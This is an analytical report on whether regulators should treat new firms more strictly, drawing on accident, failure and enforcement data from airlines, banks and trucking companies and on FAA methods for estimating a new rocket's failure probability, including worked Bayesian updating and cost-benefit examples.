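A company that is short of cash and cannot borrow may put off maintenance or training, and if it is close to bankruptcy, its owners have little left to lose from a crash. Economic theory is inconclusive, though. Moses and Savage point out that other airlines usually buy a failing one, and an accident would lower the price its owners receive. They add that, to build a reputation, a newcomer might spend more on safety than incumbents do. That incentive is probably weak, because passengers cannot see how safe an airline is and soon forget a crash. In a study of 13 accidents from 1978 to 1985, which Rose describes in her review, the airline lost on average only 10% to 15% of one month's traffic.

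Rose's own data provide better evidence. When an airline's profit margin was 5 percentage points higher, it had about 5% fewer accidents in the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link with total accidents grew stronger when she gave each airline its own baseline accident rate, so the same airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years. This counts against the idea that profits and safety go together only because some airlines have good managers.

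The link between margins and accidents seems strongest at small airlines, which Rose defined as those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year. Air Florida, World, Midway and New York Air were in this group. Among small airlines, margins 5 percentage points higher were associated with 10% to 13% fewer accidents, while the six largest airlines showed no clear effect. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out the same effect at airlines of every size.

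If a newcomer lost 10% of its revenue while established airlines made a 5% profit, Rose's estimates for airlines of all sizes imply that it would have about 16% more accidents and at least 60% more fatal ones. That could account for a substantial part of the threefold difference in fatal accidents in GAO's data for 1990–94, but it is far less than a twelvefold difference.

The financial check that GAO described for new airlines covers only the money a company starts with, but new banks became fragile after they had spent their starting money. To address this cause, a licensing condition would have to require a minimum reserve throughout the risky years.

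### Different work

Newcomers may also have more accidents because they do more dangerous work. Rose estimated that Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of otherwise similar airlines. A new airline in Alaska would therefore look dangerous next to the national average even if it flew as safely as its local competitors.

One way to remove this effect is to compare companies on the same routes. Barnett did this in *World Airline Safety* for airlines from rich and developing countries over 2000–05. Across all their flights, the death risk was 1 in 13 million on the rich countries' airlines and 1 in 1.5 million on the others, nearly nine times as high. On routes between a rich and a developing country, which both groups flew, the risk was 1 in 1.5 million for both. Barnett concluded that when two jet airlines compete on a route, there is very rarely a safety reason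 to prefer one of them.

The equal risks are weaker evidence than they look. Barnett's figures imply about 4.5 full crashes on these shared routes in six years, so each group's estimated risk may depend on only two or so. With so few crashes, one group could be several times as dangerous as the other despite the equal estimates. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) acknowledge that fatal crashes are so rare that even a lopsided split between airlines is unlikely to be statistically significant. Airlines from developing countries that fly to rich ones may also be the best airlines in their home countries. The comparison did not involve newcomers, so it shows how much the choice of routes can matter but not that it explains the record of new airlines.

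Commuter airlines that flew as part of the Allegheny (later USAir) system matched the jet airlines' safety record over 1970–80, although commuter airlines in general had much worse records. Rose thinks easier routes and better aircraft were probably not the only reasons, so how the companies were run may also have mattered.

If a newcomer's record is worse because its work is more demanding, a regulator can restrict it to less demanding work at first. The regulator should also compare the newcomer with incumbents that do the same work, or it may penalise a company for serving difficult places.

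### Firms that enter and leave

A group of new firms can become safer with age, as if the firms were learning, even if none of them improves. This happens when the less safe firms close sooner. In a hypothetical group of 100 new airlines that fly equally often, 80 are careful and have 1 accident per 100,000 departures, and 20 are careless and have 6. The group's rate is 2.0 in the first year. If half of the remaining careless airlines and a tenth of the remaining careful ones close each year, the rate falls to 1.6 in the second year, 1.4 in the third and 1.1 in the fifth.

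This selection effect also makes incumbents look good, because that group contains only firms that lasted. In the airline data, an unsafe company that closes after three years adds its accidents to the newcomers' total and never appears among the incumbents. In trucking, chameleon carriers, which re-register as new companies to escape their safety records, widen the gap further.

However, selection cannot be the whole explanation. It should make a group's rate fall from the beginning, but the incident rates of new airlines and the failure rates of new banks both rose at first. In trucking, newcomers that had survived 18 months and passed an audit still crashed more often per vehicle than established carriers.

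What a regulator should do depends partly on whether new firms learn to be safer or the careless ones close. If every firm learns, the regulator can reasonably end strict conditions after a fixed period. If the careless firms stay just as dangerous until they close, the regulator gains more by finding them early, through tougher entry checks and inspections, than by waiting.

### Closer watching

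Newcomers' records can also look worse because the regulator looks harder, as the FAA did with large new airlines. The last column of this table, calculated from GAO's figures, adjusts for the difference:

| Airlines, 1990–94 | Departures per inspection | Enforcement cases per 100,000 departures | Enforcement cases per 1,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, large | 20.3 | 64.3 | 13.0 |
| Established, large | 65.5 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
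| New, commuter | 113.1 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Established, commuter | 107.8 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

The gap per inspection among large airlines could still include some detection bias. FAA field offices differed in how readily they opened cases, and inspectors may have looked more closely on each visit to a new airline. But repeated inspections of one airline may find less each time, in which case the true gap would be wider. GAO found no clear pattern between how often the FAA inspected an airline and how many problems it had, so inspectors do not seem to have consistently focused on the airlines with more problems. Most cases were also minor. Of 2,286 cases opened in 1993 with a known outcome, two-thirds ended in an administrative action such as a warning notice, a quarter ended in no action, and fewer than 1% ended in the FAA revoking a certificate.

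Detection bias matters less for accidents, which are hard to hide, but it can badly distort incident counts. Rose estimated that international flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as similar domestic flights. She thought poor reporting was probably at least part of the reason, since the FAA knew less about what happened abroad.

A record with few violations from the 1980s is weak evidence that an airline, new or old, was following the rules, because inspectors were checking too little. GAO reported in 1987 that after deregulation the FAA had cut its inspection force and put certifying new airlines ahead of regular inspections of existing ones. Moses and Savage cite an estimate that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985.

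The regulator has to correct for this, for example by inspecting a random sample of flights at the same rate in both groups, because no condition on a newcomer's licence can do so.

### Newness or adolescence

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organisations are more likely to fail than old ones, which he called the "liability of newness". People in a new organisation must learn jobs that nobody there has done before, cooperate with strangers and win customers who already have ties to older organisations. On this theory the risk is highest at the start and falls as the organisation settles down. Later theorists proposed a "liability of adolescence", in which a new organisation starts with money and goodwill that protect it for a while. Its risk therefore starts low, rises as these run out and then falls among the survivors. Both theories are about organisations closing,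 so applying them to accidents requires a further argument.

GAO's data allow a rough test. The table gives rates per 100,000 departures, and the established figure for enforcement covers established commuters only.

| Year of operation | Incidents, all new airlines | Enforcement cases, new commuter airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
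| 5 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Established | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Both columns start near the established airlines' rate, peak in the third year and return to that level or below by the fifth. The low incident rate in the first year is probably not due to chance. If the rate had been constant over the first three years, 12 or fewer of the 112 incidents would have fallen in the first year only about 2% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher, because incidents clustered in a few airlines. The 13 accidents are too few to show when the accident rate peaked.

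Adolescence therefore fits the airline data better than newness does, and it fits the bank failures better still, since they were near zero at first and peaked around the seventh year. The trucking evidence is closer to newness, since safety violations were most frequent among the youngest carriers and fell steadily with age. The crash data do not settle the question, because the 1998 study left out carriers in their first year.

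The way each industry admitted newcomers may explain the difference. Airlines had to pass FAA checks and banks had to raise capital before they could open, so they started with some capability or capital in place, while trucking companies needed little more than registration and insurance. This is a conjecture based on only three industries, but if it is right, the entry check itself produces part of the good first year. A regulator who checked applicants carefully at entry would then learn less from a clean first year.

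### Newness, size, growth and work

New firms are usually small, and small firms can have bad safety records at any age. Moses and Savage report that in 1979–85 the 20 largest US commuter airlines had 0.67 passenger deaths per million boardings, the next 30 had 1.21 and the rest had 4.08. The rate for large jet airlines was 0.38. If most newcomers were in the smallest group, they would look dangerous compared with the industry average even if age made no difference.

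Comparisons between firms of similar size come closer to isolating the effect of being new. In trucking, FMCSA matched newcomers with established carriers by fleet size, and the newcomers still had twice as many crashes per vehicle. In banking, DeYoung compared new banks with small established banks in the same local markets and found that the new banks failed nearly three times as often. But in airlines, Evans held other characteristics constant and found that new entrants had less than half the accident rate of similar established airlines. However, he counted all accidents, and the newcomers' excess was mostly in fatal ones.

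The type of work also matters. New airlines' excess accident rate in 1990–94 fell from 69% to 37% after adjusting for the fact that most of their departures were commuter flights. The effect of growth is the hardest to separate from the effect of being new, because every new firm has to grow. Separating them would require comparing newcomers with incumbents that were expanding equally fast, which none of the airline or trucking studies did.

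Some of the risk seems to come from being new. Only a new firm has procedures that nobody in the company has used yet, or a starting reserve that it has never had to replace from its own earnings, and a licence condition that lasts for a firm's first years is a reasonable response to both. An established company can also be small, grow rapidly or do dangerous work, and a condition based on age would miss those risks. Air Florida was flying within its own state before 1978, so a rule that counted all its years of flying could have treated it as established by the time of its crash. A rule that applied to any airline whose fleet or traffic had grown fivefold would have covered it.

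## What happened when regulators treated newcomers more strictly

The FAA promised to inspect new airlines more closely, the FDIC required new banks to hold more capital, and FMCSA audited new trucking companies soon after they started. None of the agencies introduced its rules in a way that would show whether they worked, such as by applying them to only some newcomers. Apart from one trial of training in Montana, the evidence is indirect.

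### Closer surveillance of new airlines

After the ValuJet crash in May 1996, the FAA gave a task force 90 days to review how it inspected airlines. The task force made 31 recommendations that September, including that the FAA watch new airlines more closely for at least their first five years, keep their growth at a safe pace, and review them regularly with the Department of Transportation. Flight International reported that the FAA would limit how much maintenance new airlines could contract out.

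FAA field offices had already been inspecting large new airlines more often than established ones, but very unevenly. GAO found that the rate among the ten busiest new airlines ranged from one inspection every 8 departures to one every 92. A national policy could at least have made inspection rates more consistent.

The task force's leaders expected the FAA to carry out most of the recommendations within three to six months. Nearly 18 months later, only 9 of the 31 were complete, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998). The FAA had hired 146 more inspectors and now required new airlines to follow the aircraft manufacturer's maintenance programme. But it did not expect to have the five-year surveillance in place until October 1999, and it had not finished its work on controlling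 growth. FAA managers had also closed four recommendations without doing what the task force intended.

Part of the delay came from the FAA's decision to rebuild its whole inspection system instead of just sending more inspectors to new airlines. This was reasonable, because more inspections of the same kind might have found little. GAO noted in 1999 that inspectors had reported no problems in 96% of their inspections in fiscal years 1990 to 1996. Under the new system, teams used checklists to examine whether an airline had sound safety procedures and followed them. But the FAA first applied it, in October 1998, to the ten largest passenger airlines, all well past their fifth year. GAO thought the system promising but rushed, and the FAA agreed not to extend it until it had fixed the early problems.

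GAO reports that a national certification team gave field offices extra help reviewing new airlines during certification and their first year of operation. But new airlines' incident rates had risen only after the first year, when the team's help had ended.

By 2005 the new system covered 16 airlines. The FAA still watched 99 smaller passenger airlines under its older programme, to which it had added some inspections based on risk. GAO found that 77% of the required inspections at the 25 largest of these airlines came from a fixed national list, and officials in 11 of the 13 field offices it contacted said they were short of inspectors. The FAA had no process for evaluating the risk-based inspections, and its database did not record whether airlines had dealt with the risks inspectors identified. Many of the 99 airlines were long established, so these findings apply to smaller airlines in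 general.

Even if the FAA had acted promptly, accident counts could hardly have shown whether closer surveillance worked. The large new airlines of 1990–94 had four accidents in about 296,000 departures. If surveillance had halved the risk, a later group of airlines with as many departures would have had two accidents on average. But with no change in risk, that group would still have had a 24% chance of two or fewer. Incidents are common enough to show an effect, since the 1990–94 group had 34, but closer surveillance also uncovers more of them, which can hide a real improvement.

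### Capital, examinations and business plans for new banks

During a US bank's first years, known as its de novo period, the FDIC examines it more often and must approve any major change to its business plan. The bank must also keep capital of at least 8% of its assets. Using the business plan rule to block heavy lending to builders and developers might have prevented some of the failures after 2008.

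DeYoung estimated from data on the 1980s that new banks became more likely to fail than established ones after about four years and were riskiest at around seven. The FDIC's seven-year period of stricter supervision for new banks, in force from August 2009 to 2016, fits that pattern better than the three-year period used before and after it, which ended before the risk was highest.

The evidence for the capital requirement is also fairly good. DeYoung thought that the closer link between capital and failure among new banks justified then-recent increases in the minimum they had to hold. A floor of 8% would have affected many banks at the dangerous ages, since capital averaged close to 8% of assets at banks between three and ten years old in his 1988–94 data. Founders who raise more money may also be better managers, so requiring more capital of everyone might prevent fewer failures than his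 results suggest. But capital absorbs losses whoever runs the bank, so the requirement should still prevent some failures.

The evidence for being strict about who gets a charter is weaker. DeYoung did not find that banks opened under easy-entry chartering policies failed more often, which suggests that stricter regulators gained little from their extra selectivity. The finding does not show that regulators could do without entry checks, because even the more generous ones required an application and starting capital.

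Some states had laws that restricted other banks from buying new banks, and these laws may have done harm. DeYoung found that they were associated with higher failure rates. A likely reason is that a struggling bank has fewer ways to avoid failure if it can't be sold.

In *De Novo Bank Exit*, DeYoung (2003) wrote that the evidence on rules meant to make new banks less fragile was mixed. The seven-year period has hardly been tested, because very few banks opened while it was in force.

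### Why banks stopped opening

An average of 185 new banks opened in the United States each year from 1960 to 2006, compared with fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024 (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson 2026, *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*). After earlier recessions, new charters had always recovered as the economy grew.

Many bankers blamed regulation. James Chessin, then chief economist of the American Bankers Association, told InsideSources that low interest rates were one reason but not the only one. If the bankers are right, the FDIC's stricter treatment of newcomers may have helped discourage new banks by making them less profitable and their founders less free to change course.

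In *Where Are All the New Banks*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) tested whether regulation caused the fall in new banks. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, but their staff paper does not represent its views. They used data from 1976 to 2013 to model how economic growth, interest rates and other conditions affect the decision to open a bank. Interest rates matter because banks earn much of their income from the gap between what they charge on loans and what they pay on deposits, which tends to shrink when rates are near zero. They estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation.

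Regulation did not necessarily cause the other 25%. Adams and Gramlich found its separate effect harder to quantify, and other changes could account for some of that share. Their estimate also depends on the assumption that founders responded to the weak economy after 2008 much as they had to earlier weak conditions.

If low interest rates and a weak economy had been the main obstacles to opening new banks, many more should have opened once conditions improved. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate to 2.5% in 2018 and to more than 5% in 2023, and the operating income of small local banks rose markedly, but few new banks opened. Adams and Gramlich therefore probably gave economic conditions too much weight, or some other obstacle had become important by then.

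Jones and colleagues think the other obstacle was mainly technology. Online banking lets established banks serve distant customers without a local branch, so new banks can find fewer places with little competition. Large banks can also spread the cost of software over more customers. In the paper's model of yearly charters from 1960 to 2023, fewer banks opened as private investment in information technology grew. Economic growth and higher interest rates were associated with more new banks, while a greater volume of federal regulation and higher average opening capital were associated with fewer.

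The result for opening capital suggests that the condition with the best evidence behind it may also keep newcomers out. But the model has only 64 yearly observations, and investment in technology rose over most of the period, so it could be a proxy for other things that changed at the same time. The measure of regulation is also crude because it counts pages of federal rules for the whole economy.

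The seven-year rule cannot have been the main reason why banks stopped opening, because openings stayed far below 185 a year after the FDIC returned to a three-year period in 2016. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015) counted about three new banks a year since 2010. If that rate held through 2014, an average below seven for 2010–24 means that fewer than nine a year opened in 2015–24. This figure is rough because researchers count new banks differently (Adams and Gramlich put the number after the crisis at less than one a year). The longer period may still have deterred a few founders, and other rules from after the crisis stayed in force.

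Jones and colleagues concluded in 2026 that changes in economic or regulatory policy might increase the number of new banks but were unlikely to restore it to its pre-recession level. A regulator who relaxed the conditions now should therefore expect only a modest increase. New banks are an important source of credit for small businesses and farms, so having fewer of them does harm even if regulation caused only part of the decline.

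### Audits and training for new trucking companies

FMCSA began auditing new trucking companies under a rule it issued in 2002, three years after Congress ordered the audits. A company remains a new entrant for at least 18 months and until it passes the audit, according to the Western Transportation Institute (2016), a research centre at Montana State University. It must also have no unpaid fines and must not have failed any fuller review in the meantime. There are 32,000 to 35,000 audits a year, according to FMCSA's *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015). For many small companies, the audit is the only time a government official looks at how they manage safety as a whole.

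Nobody has shown directly whether the audit prevents crashes, because every new company was supposed to have one, which left no unaudited group for comparison. Companies that passed still had about twice as many crashes per vehicle as established companies of similar size, but the gap might have been wider without the audit.

The share of companies that fail the audit is no better as a measure of safety, because FMCSA has changed how hard it is to pass. It tightened the criteria in a 2008 rule, then relaxed them through guidance so that its staff would have fewer correction plans to review. Among new companies in states near Montana, the failure rate fell from 39.2% in 2011 to 17.1% in 2013.

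FMCSA paid for a more ambitious program in Montana. In 2005–06 an instructor spent half a day with the owner or manager of each of 221 new companies, explaining the safety rules. The instructor then asked them to prepare the records required for the audit and offered to check them in a mock audit. 117 companies did this and 104 did not. FMCSA compared both groups with 6,434 new companies from nearby states that had received no training, using data up to August 2009.

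A second round followed in 2010–12 with 243 companies. This time the managers trained in small groups, had a session with a business mentor and signed an agreement to complete the mock audit. The results come from the trial's report and from Stowe:

| | Trained companies | Untrained companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06: crashes per driver | 0.060 and 0.065 (two groups) | 0.112 |
| 2010–12: crashes per driver | 0.067 | 0.085 |
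| 2010–12: failed the safety audit in 2011 | 5.6% | 39.2% |
| 2010–12: inactive within 600 days | 6.5% | 22.5% |

In the first round, the trained companies had 42% to 46% fewer crashes per driver than the untrained companies. Inspectors had recorded 431 of the trained companies' drivers at the roadside. If the crash rates cover roughly the same drivers, the trained companies had about 27 crashes, compared with the 48 expected at the untrained companies' rate. A count of 27 is compatible with an average of 18 to 39, which is below 48, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

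However, the Montana companies chose whether to take the training. Suppose half of all new companies are careful and have 0.060 crashes per driver, and the other half are careless and have 0.164. The average is 0.112, the same as in the untrained group. If only the careful companies accept the training, the trained group will have 0.060 crashes per driver even if the training teaches them nothing. Comparing all the Montana companies offered training, including those that refused, with companies in nearby states would have avoided this problem. In the first round, FMCSA could not determine how many companies had refused. In the second round it could, and those companies did worse than the trained ones, but that would also happen if the careless companies were the ones that refused.

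The mock audit results also raise doubts about FMCSA's explanation. FMCSA argued that companies that completed the mock audit had adopted a "safety culture", as shown by their better roadside inspection results. Trained companies that skipped the mock audit did not have significantly better inspection results than untrained ones, yet their crash rate was about as low as that of the companies that completed it. If training prevented crashes by improving compliance, the companies that skipped the audit should have had a higher crash rate than those that completed it. Their low rate makes more sense if owners who volunteered for training were already running safer companies, although that rate is based on only about ten crashes.

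The second round's crash result is weaker. Trained companies had 0.067 crashes per driver, 21% below the untrained companies' 0.085. Stowe reports "nearly 30% fewer crashes per driver" and gives the exact figure as 26.87%, but that is how much higher the untrained companies' rate was. The difference was statistically significant only at the 90% level. The analysis also covered only 170 of the 243 companies. It left out the 39 that had not completed the mock audit, and dropping the least committed companies makes training look better. The large gap in audit failures is unsurprising, since the training included a rehearsal of the audit.

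The share of companies that accepted the offer of voluntary training fell from 59% near the start of the second round to 8% at the end. FMCSA attributed the fall partly to its own easing of the audit, which led new companies to think they had little to worry about. Companies' willingness to take the training seems to have depended on their fear of failing the compulsory audit. FMCSA concluded that only compulsory training would reach the most resistant companies, but the trial tested training least on those companies.

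The trial also lacked an independent evaluation. The Western Transportation Institute's *Evaluation of Montana's "New Entrant Safety Assurance Program"* was supposed to follow the companies for five years, but it ended in September 2006, the month FMCSA stopped paying for the first round of training. The SAGE Corporation, the contractor that ran the training, produced the 2015 report.

In 2012, Congress ordered FMCSA to create a written exam for applicants. In April 2024, Stowe told an FMCSA research forum that the agency was "10 years late" and still planning how to create it.

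### How much evidence each condition has

Financial cushions are the best-supported requirement, but only in banking. Researchers understand how capital prevents a bank from failing, and capital predicted failure better among new banks than among established ones. The case for requiring a cushion to prevent accidents is weaker because it depends mostly on Rose's finding that airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. Her data do not show whether a reserve would have prevented those accidents.

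Training has the largest measured effect on crashes, but that estimate comes from volunteers. The effect of compulsory training could be close to the roughly 40% measured in Montana's first round, or close to zero. Half a day of instruction costs a company little, so a regulator could reasonably require it on this evidence, provided it did not relax other conditions in return.

The evidence on entry checks is mixed. New airlines and new banks, which had to pass substantial checks, had good early records, and nuclear reactors that waited longer for a licence later had fewer safety events. But DeYoung's result on easy-entry charters suggests that making an existing check stricter may add little. Financial checks also did not ensure that a company would last. GAO found that 33 of the 90 airlines that passed the US checks and began flying between 1990 and mid-1995 had stopped by July 1995.

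Closer monitoring has the least evidence of benefit, even though all three agencies used it. The FAA was slow to carry out its plan, and it would have needed decades of flying to see an effect on accidents. FMCSA could have detected any effect on crashes much sooner by initially giving the written exam to a randomly chosen half of one year's roughly 34,000 new companies. The same method would work for earlier audits or extra inspections. If each company had one truck and crashed as often as recent graduates of the new-entrant programme, each half would have about 1,470 crashes in two years. A condition that prevented a tenth of the crashes in one half would produce a difference of about 147, nearly three times what chance would typically cause.

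## From a group's record to a licence condition

A regulator that has decided to treat newcomers more strictly can use the accident rate of earlier newcomers to help decide how strictly, and for how long. It starts by assuming that each newcomer has that rate, then adjusts the estimate as the firm builds its own record. It keeps a licence condition in place only while the estimated rate is high enough to justify the condition's cost.

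### Combining the group's rate with the firm's own

A regulator cannot know a new airline's true accident rate, λ, but it can say which values are plausible before the airline has flown. Statisticians often use a gamma distribution for this because it allows only positive values and combines easily with accident counts. Its density is proportional to

λ^(*a* − 1) × *e*^(−*b*λ)

where *a* is called the shape and *b* is a number of departures. The mean is *a*/*b*, so a regulator who wants to start at the group's rate, *m*, sets *b* = *a*/*m*.

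Suppose the airline then makes *n* departures and has *k* accidents. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and its probability is proportional to λ^*k* × *e*^(−*n*λ). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The mean of the new distribution is the updated estimate:

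updated estimate = (*a* + *k*) / (*a*/*m* + *n*)

In effect, the regulator credits the newcomer with *a* accidents in *a*/*m* departures before its first flight, then adds what really happens.

The estimate would fall slowly at the airline rates for 1990–94, which were 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures for large new airlines and 0.30 for large established ones. With a shape of 1, a new airline starts as if it had already had one accident in about 74,000 departures. Its estimate reaches 0.30 when that total grows to 333,000, so the airline must make about 259,000 departures of its own without an accident. All 29 large new airlines in GAO's study together made about 296,000 in five years. An airline with ten aircraft, each making six flights a day, would need almost 12 years.

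The average large new airline made only about 10,000 departures in GAO's data. If it had no accidents, its estimate would fall from 1.35 to 1.19.

### What the shape means

The shape describes how much newcomers differ. A low shape means most are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, so a clean record is good evidence that an airline is one of the safe ones. A high shape means they are all much alike, so one airline's record adds little to what the regulator already knew about the group. Every airline in the table starts at 1.35, and all rates are per 100,000 departures.

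| Shape | Share of newcomers assumed to be below the incumbents' 0.30 | Estimate after 50,000 departures, no accident | Estimate after 50,000 departures, one accident | Accident-free departures needed to reach 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.57 | 1.72 | 130,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.81 | 1.61 | 259,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 1.10 | 1.47 | 778,000 |

The choice of shape changes the answer sixfold, and we can't tell from the accident data which shape is right. Of the 29 airlines, 26 had no accident. If all 29 had flown equally often, a shape of 0.5 would predict 25.7 airlines without an accident, a shape of 1 would predict 25.5 and a shape of 3 would predict 25.3.

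Incidents are more informative. If the 176 incidents on new airlines of all sizes had been spread at random over 79 equally busy airlines, about 9 airlines would have had no incidents, but 41 had none. This points to a low shape parameter, although some of the unevenness must come from airlines that flew very little. The incident counts are also useful only if the airlines with many incidents are the ones likely to have accidents, which is doubtful.

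The starting rate is also uncertain. With a shape of 1, an airline that started at 0.37, the bottom of the rate's 95% interval, would need 63,000 accident-free departures to reach 0.30, and one that started at 3.5, the top of the interval, would need 305,000.

The formula also assumes that a firm's true rate never changes, which was not the case for new banks. A regulator with evidence that risk rises after a quiet start should give less credit for the early years, or none.

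### When a condition is worth its cost

A condition is worth imposing when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs. For each departure, that means

estimated accident rate × share of accidents prevented × harm per accident > cost of the condition

Suppose a condition prevents a quarter of accidents, the average accident does $50 million of harm and the condition costs $100 per departure. These figures are invented, and the average harm has to be well below that of a major crash because most accidents in the official count are much less serious. At the newcomers' rate of 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures, the condition prevents about $169 of harm per departure, so it is worth having, but at the incumbents' rate of 0.30 it prevents only about $38. It breaks even at a rate of 0.8.

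That break-even point also determines when the condition should end. With a shape of 1, an airline's estimate falls to 0.8 after about 51,000 departures without an accident. With one accident, that would take about 176,000 departures in total. The regulator could write both numbers into the licence, so a new airline would know from the start what it had to do to be treated like an incumbent.

Every newcomer bears the cost of the condition, including those that would never have had an accident. Of the 29 large new airlines, 26 had none. If the condition had prevented a quarter of the group's four accidents, the 29 airlines would together have paid about $30 million to prevent one accident. That would be worthwhile if the accident would have cost $50 million, but not if it would have cost $20 million. The lack of accidents at 26 airlines doesn't show that the condition would have been wasted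 on them, because an airline with the group's average accident rate would have had an 87% chance of no accidents in 10,000 departures.

If a condition is so expensive that it keeps firms out, passengers lose the lower fares that a new competitor might have brought. Keeping newcomers out also prevents fewer accidents than they had, because many of their passengers would fly with an incumbent instead. At the incumbents' rate, the same flights would have produced about 0.9 accidents, so excluding the newcomers would have prevented about three accidents rather than four. Some passengers would have driven, which is more dangerous than flying with either group.

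The regulator should use its best estimate of the rate in this comparison. Using 3.5, the top of the confidence interval, would make even a condition costing $400 per departure look worthwhile. Uncertainty is a reason to collect more information, for example by requiring newcomers to report more, but it does not increase the expected harm.

### Accidents that must not happen even once

The method requires data on accidents. If a single accident would be intolerable, the group has no record from which to calculate a starting rate, and the regulator cannot let one accumulate, because the first event that could correct a mistaken estimate would be the disaster the licence was supposed to prevent.

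Years without a catastrophe do little to fill the gap. Suppose a regulator will accept no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 years of a firm's operation, and its initial estimate for a newcomer is one in 100 years, with a shape of 1. The firm would need 9,900 years without a catastrophe to bring the estimate down to the limit. Even if the regulator pooled the records of 29 firms, each would need about 340 years.

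Cost-benefit analysis fails as well. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, a condition that prevented it would be worth $1 billion a year at an annual probability of one in 1,000, but $10 million a year at one in 100,000. A firm's record over its first decades could not show which probability is closer to the truth, so the decision depends almost entirely on the probability assumed at the start.

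A regulator in this position can require evidence other than accidents, such as tests, engineering analysis or counts of lesser failures. It can also limit how much harm a failure could do, which makes failures tolerable and lets a record build up. US regulators do this with rockets. A new rocket is likely to fail, but if it flies over the sea or an empty area, it will probably destroy only itself and its cargo.

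### A real rule: the first flight of a new rocket

The FAA licenses commercial launches as well as airlines, and part 450 of its regulations requires a launch operator to estimate the probability that its vehicle will fail. Under the August 2026 text of *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of the regulations, the estimate for a vehicle with fewer than two flights must account for "all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own flights. An operator with no record therefore starts with the record of other operators. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) contained the same duty, and all launch licensing has come under part 450 since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

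The regulation does not specify a failure probability. In 2000 the FAA proposed using 0.31 for the first 15 flights of any new vehicle and 0.10 for the next 15, but it later dropped this method as too rigid. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), developed with the US Air Force, instead explains how to calculate the probability for these vehicles, which are rockets that fly only once.

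The guide's main evidence is the worldwide record of new rockets from 1980 to 2002. Operators that had never had a successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts (73%), while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28%). If both groups had been equally likely to fail, the inexperienced one would have had eight or more of the 13 failures only about 2% of the time. But the FAA counted a developer as experienced only if it had already produced a rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less. This partly selects for successful companies, so the gap may overstate the effect of experience itself.

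For the first two flights, the guide uses the top of the 60% confidence interval for the group's failure rate. It does not list the resulting values, but the method gives about 0.86 for a first-time developer and 0.40 for an experienced one. The FAA may then adjust the figure for the operator's experience and other factors. This adjustment is in the guidance but not in the regulation, which mentions the experience of an operator's team only as something to consider when dividing the failure probability among the phases of a flight.

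After two flights, the guide stops using the group's record and uses only the vehicle's own. A first-time developer's assumed probability of failure then falls from 0.86 to 0.28 if its first two rockets succeed, and to 0.72 even if both fail. The FAA can correct this, since its table allows any value between 0.45 and 1.00 after two failures, but a method that kept the group's record would not have the problem.

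The FAA now prefers such a method. *Probability of Failure Analysis*, its draft circular of August 2025, advises most operators to keep using similar vehicles' flights after a new vehicle's second flight, because one vehicle's history is usually too short to rely on. The circular describes updating the group's record with the vehicle's own as a common approach. The reasoning is the same as in the airline example, but with a beta distribution instead of a gamma because each launch either succeeds or fails. The calculation adds half a failure and half a success to the group's counts, then adds the new vehicle's flights.

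In the draft's newer data, new operators' new vehicles failed on 19 of 67 first and second flights (28%). The FAA split these flights into three categories by whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the vehicle had a brand-new engine. One category had 10 failures in 14 flights (71%), and the other two had 4 in 27 (15%) and 5 in 26 (19%). If all the flights had been equally risky, a given group of 14 would have had ten or more of the 19 failures about once in 5,000 tries. That overstates the evidence if the FAA tried several ways of dividing the flights before choosing this one, but the gap is very large. The FAA concluded that the two categories with lower failure rates were too similar to treat separately.

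An operator may also count the flights of similar vehicles at less than full weight. The weight plays the same part as the shape in the airline example, since both decide how much of the group's record a newcomer inherits. This table compares the guide's method, starting from 8 failures in 11, with the draft's approach, starting from 10 in 14:

| Assumed failure probability | Before the first flight | After two successes | After two failures |
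|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 guide | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 2025 draft, group counted in full | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 2025 draft, group counted at a quarter | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Under the draft's approach, the estimate falls after successes and rises after failures, as it should. It also stays high for longer than under the guide, so two successful flights would lower a newcomer's estimate much less.

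### Which earlier rockets are similar

Under the draft, an operator chooses the comparison group by setting criteria, collecting the flights that meet them and testing whether the criteria separate vehicles with different failure rates. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, the developer's approach to reliability and how the organisation works. The FAA notes that companies that develop rockets by launching early and learning from failures fail more often on their first flights than companies that try to remove weaknesses beforehand.

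The organisational criteria include the independence and authority of the safety staff, the extent of training, staff turnover and the company's safety culture. An operator can rarely see inside a competitor, so the FAA accepts indirect evidence, such as what customers required or how valuable the cargo was. An operator could therefore pick a flattering comparison group. The statistical test catches criteria that make no difference to the failure rate, but an operator could still leave out one that does.

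Only relevant experience counts. Amateur rockets don't prepare a company for orbital ones, and launching a vehicle is different from bringing one back through the atmosphere. A company can also become partly new again if it switches to a different type of propulsion or a much larger stage, because its earlier flights may then count for less or not at all. The FAA cites SpaceX's move from Falcon 1 to the first version of Falcon 9 as an example of a change that large.

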